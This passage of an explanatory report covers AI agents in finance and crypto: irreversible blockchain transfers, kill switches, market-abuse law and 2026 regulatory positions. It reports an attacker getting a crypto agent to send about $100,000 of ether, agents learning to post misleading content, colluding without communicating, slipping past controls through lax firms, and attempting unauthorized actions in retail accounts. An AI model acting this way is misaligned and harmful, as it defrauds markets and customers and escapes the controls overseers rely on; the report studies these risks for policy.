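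Stopping a transfer is just as hard. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, explain that banks handling ordinary money can block a payment, freeze an account and often reverse a mistake. On a blockchain, many computers each keep a copy of the ledger. Once they have agreed to add a transfer, nobody can normally erase it without controlling most of the network. When an attacker got a crypto agent called AIxbt to send about $100,000 worth of ether, no bank could recall the payment.

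Switching off an agent may not stop what it has started. An agent can publish a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and holds money. Even its creator usually can't change or delete it, so a fraudulent contract could keep taking victims' money after the owner had shut down the agent that published it. Marino and Juels also describe agents that run on decentralized networks, so there may be no single computer to shut down.

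Ethereum's users rewrote its ledger in 2016 to undo a large theft, and BNB Chain's operators paused the whole network after a hack in 2022. Such interventions are rare, and both of these required many participants to agree and took far longer than a crash does.

More routine control is possible when companies handle the crypto. Exchanges and firms that hold customers' wallets can block transactions, and issuers of stablecoins (tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) can often freeze the tokens. Marino and Juels point out that an agent can avoid these controls by using companies that enforce them poorly.

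They suggest research into kill switches for contracts that agents publish, tests of agents' blockchain abilities before release, and fraud detection adapted to agents. People trust many smart contracts because nobody can interfere with them, and a kill switch would remove that reason for trust. Whoever held the switch could misuse it or have it stolen.

A wallet can also enforce limits before a transfer becomes final. Its owner could use a smart contract that caps daily spending and holds large transfers for an hour. Such a hold might have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens. The blockchain's permanence, which makes mistaken transfers irreversible, would also make these limits harder to evade because the agent couldn't override the contract by arguing for an exception.

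### Manipulation, collusion and intent

The law can discourage harm that limits and halts don't prevent, but many of its rules depend on what someone intended. An agent that learned to manipulate a market by trial and error may have an owner who never intended it. The main rules treat intent differently:

| Rule | What it forbids | What the authorities must show |
|---|---|---|
| US Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Trading that moves a price or makes a market look active | A purpose of inducing others to trade |
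| US rule 10b-5 | Deception in securities trading | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness |
| US ban on spoofing in futures | Placing orders in order to cancel them | Intent to cancel before the order trades |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on trading | Behavior likely to give false signals or create an artificial price | The effect or likely effect, generally without intent |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, on false information | Spreading false or misleading information | That the person knew, or should have known, it was false |
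| US Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreements that restrain competition | An agreement |
| EU treaty, Article 101 | Agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition | Some coordination between firms |

American courts can infer intent from the design of a program. In 2015, a jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after a programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that used decoy orders. The owner of a reinforcement learner like Byrd's would have asked only for profit, and the pattern of misleading posts would exist only in the agent's numerical weights. Prosecutors could still argue that the owner was reckless, particularly if the owner left the agent running after tests or complaints had revealed the pattern.

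The EU's trading rule fits learned conduct better because it is based on the effect of the conduct. Another EU provision closely matches an agent that posts and trades. Someone who has bought an asset, comments on it publicly and profits from the effect on its price commits manipulation unless they properly disclose their interest, even if the comment isn't false. The EU reserves its criminal rules for serious, intentional cases, so an owner who had no intent would normally face an administrative penalty.

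These rules may not cover many memecoins. SEC staff said in February 2025 that typical memecoins are not securities, so the first two rules in the table would not apply to them, though general laws against fraud still would. The EU has a similar ban on manipulating crypto assets, but it covers only assets that trade on a regulated platform or that someone has applied to list on one. It may not cover a token that trades only in an automated pool.

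Learned collusion is the clearest gap in the law. Dou and colleagues' Q-learners reached their punishment strategy without communicating, and neither American nor EU law generally forbids a firm from observing its competitors' behavior and adapting to it. Regulators could change this by prohibiting collusive outcomes instead of agreements to collude. They would then need access to the programs, so that they could run tests like Tran and Yu's forced cheating to distinguish collusion from clumsy trading that looks the same. Collusion may be easier to prosecute when agents read one another's posts, because an offer to hold back if others do is evidence of coordination, even if no person wrote it.

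### Who answers for what an agent learned

Software can't pay a fine or go to prison, so people or companies have to be held responsible. Suppose a customer tells a broker's agent to grow an account, and the agent learns that false posts make its trades more profitable. The customer gave an innocent instruction. The broker supplied the agent but didn't choose the trades. The AI company supplied a general-purpose model, and the social platform hosted the posts. Each can say that someone else was better placed to prevent the harm.

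Rules that require controls avoid some of the argument over intent. The SEC didn't have to show that Knight wanted to disrupt the market, only that its safeguards were inadequate. A similar duty for AI agents could require firms to limit what an agent can do, test whether its posts change with its holdings, and stop it when they find a problem. A firm that ignored a failed test would then be liable for ignoring it, whatever the agent's reasoning.

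The duty would suit brokers and trading firms better than hobbyists, who can't run such tests. For hobbyists' agents, it would often be cheapest for the broker or the AI company to add the controls. Making either of them liable for every loss might go too far, since it would also cover losses from agents that customers had deliberately misused. When an anonymous owner runs an open model with a crypto wallet, there may be nobody who can be held liable.

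### The official positions in 2026

British regulators mostly think their existing rules can cover AI. The FCA said in 2025 that it didn't plan extra regulations for AI and would rely on its existing frameworks. Such rules are often called technology-neutral because they specify what a firm must achieve or avoid, whatever software it uses. Their supporters can point to Knight Capital, which broke a rule that doesn't mention AI but would cover an AI agent just as well. These rules also don't need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

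In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the authorities' "wait-and-see approach" for exposing the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe that the financial sector was ready for a major AI incident.

The Bank of England rejected the charge that it was waiting, and in April it agreed with the FCA to take further steps. According to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Financial Policy Committee had asked both regulators to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal reported that the Treasury Committee was still unhappy with the finance ministry, which hadn't committed to bringing major AI and cloud companies under the regime for critical suppliers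 by the end of the year.

In her June speech, Breeden came closer to the critics' view. She said that the frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be necessary. But she presented a market-wide kill switch only as something to study, and she named cyber attacks, not trading, as her most immediate concern about financial stability.

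Hall's position has shifted too. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, by the journalist Les Commons, reports that he told the Treasury Committee in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time. He said the Bank would tend to raise any concern with the firms first and then with regulators. In *Principals and Agents*, a speech on November 11, 2026, he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

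US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr had already raised similar concerns in February 2025, when he said that profit-seeking agents might converge on "coordinated market manipulation", according to InvestmentNews. He returned to the subject in Milan on November 16, 2026, with *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, his fourth speech entirely on AI within a year. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that he discussed faster bank runs and traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data.

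Barr worries that agents could increase the risk of bank runs by moving customers' deposits as soon as they detect a better interest rate or a sign of trouble, leaving banks and supervisors only minutes to respond. According to 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), he said large banks had already caught agents attempting unauthorized actions in retail accounts. He called for checks that a customer has consented to the specific action, technical limits on what agents can do, and constraints based on rules and values. He remained optimistic about AI in the long run.

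Experts interviewed for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) thought that technical hurdles and customers' inertia would keep agents from emptying banks any time soon. Inertia is a weaker protection once an agent has permission to move money, because the customer no longer has to do anything. Barr's consent check would require the customer's approval, but it would help less in a run like Silicon Valley Bank's, where customers wanted to withdraw and would have approved the transfer at once.

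The case for acting early is strongest for measures that take years to prepare, such as common records and a way to identify agents' orders, because regulators can't introduce them in the middle of a crash. It is weaker for a market-wide kill switch, because one designed before anyone understands how agents respond to it could fail like China's circuit breaker, which lasted four days.
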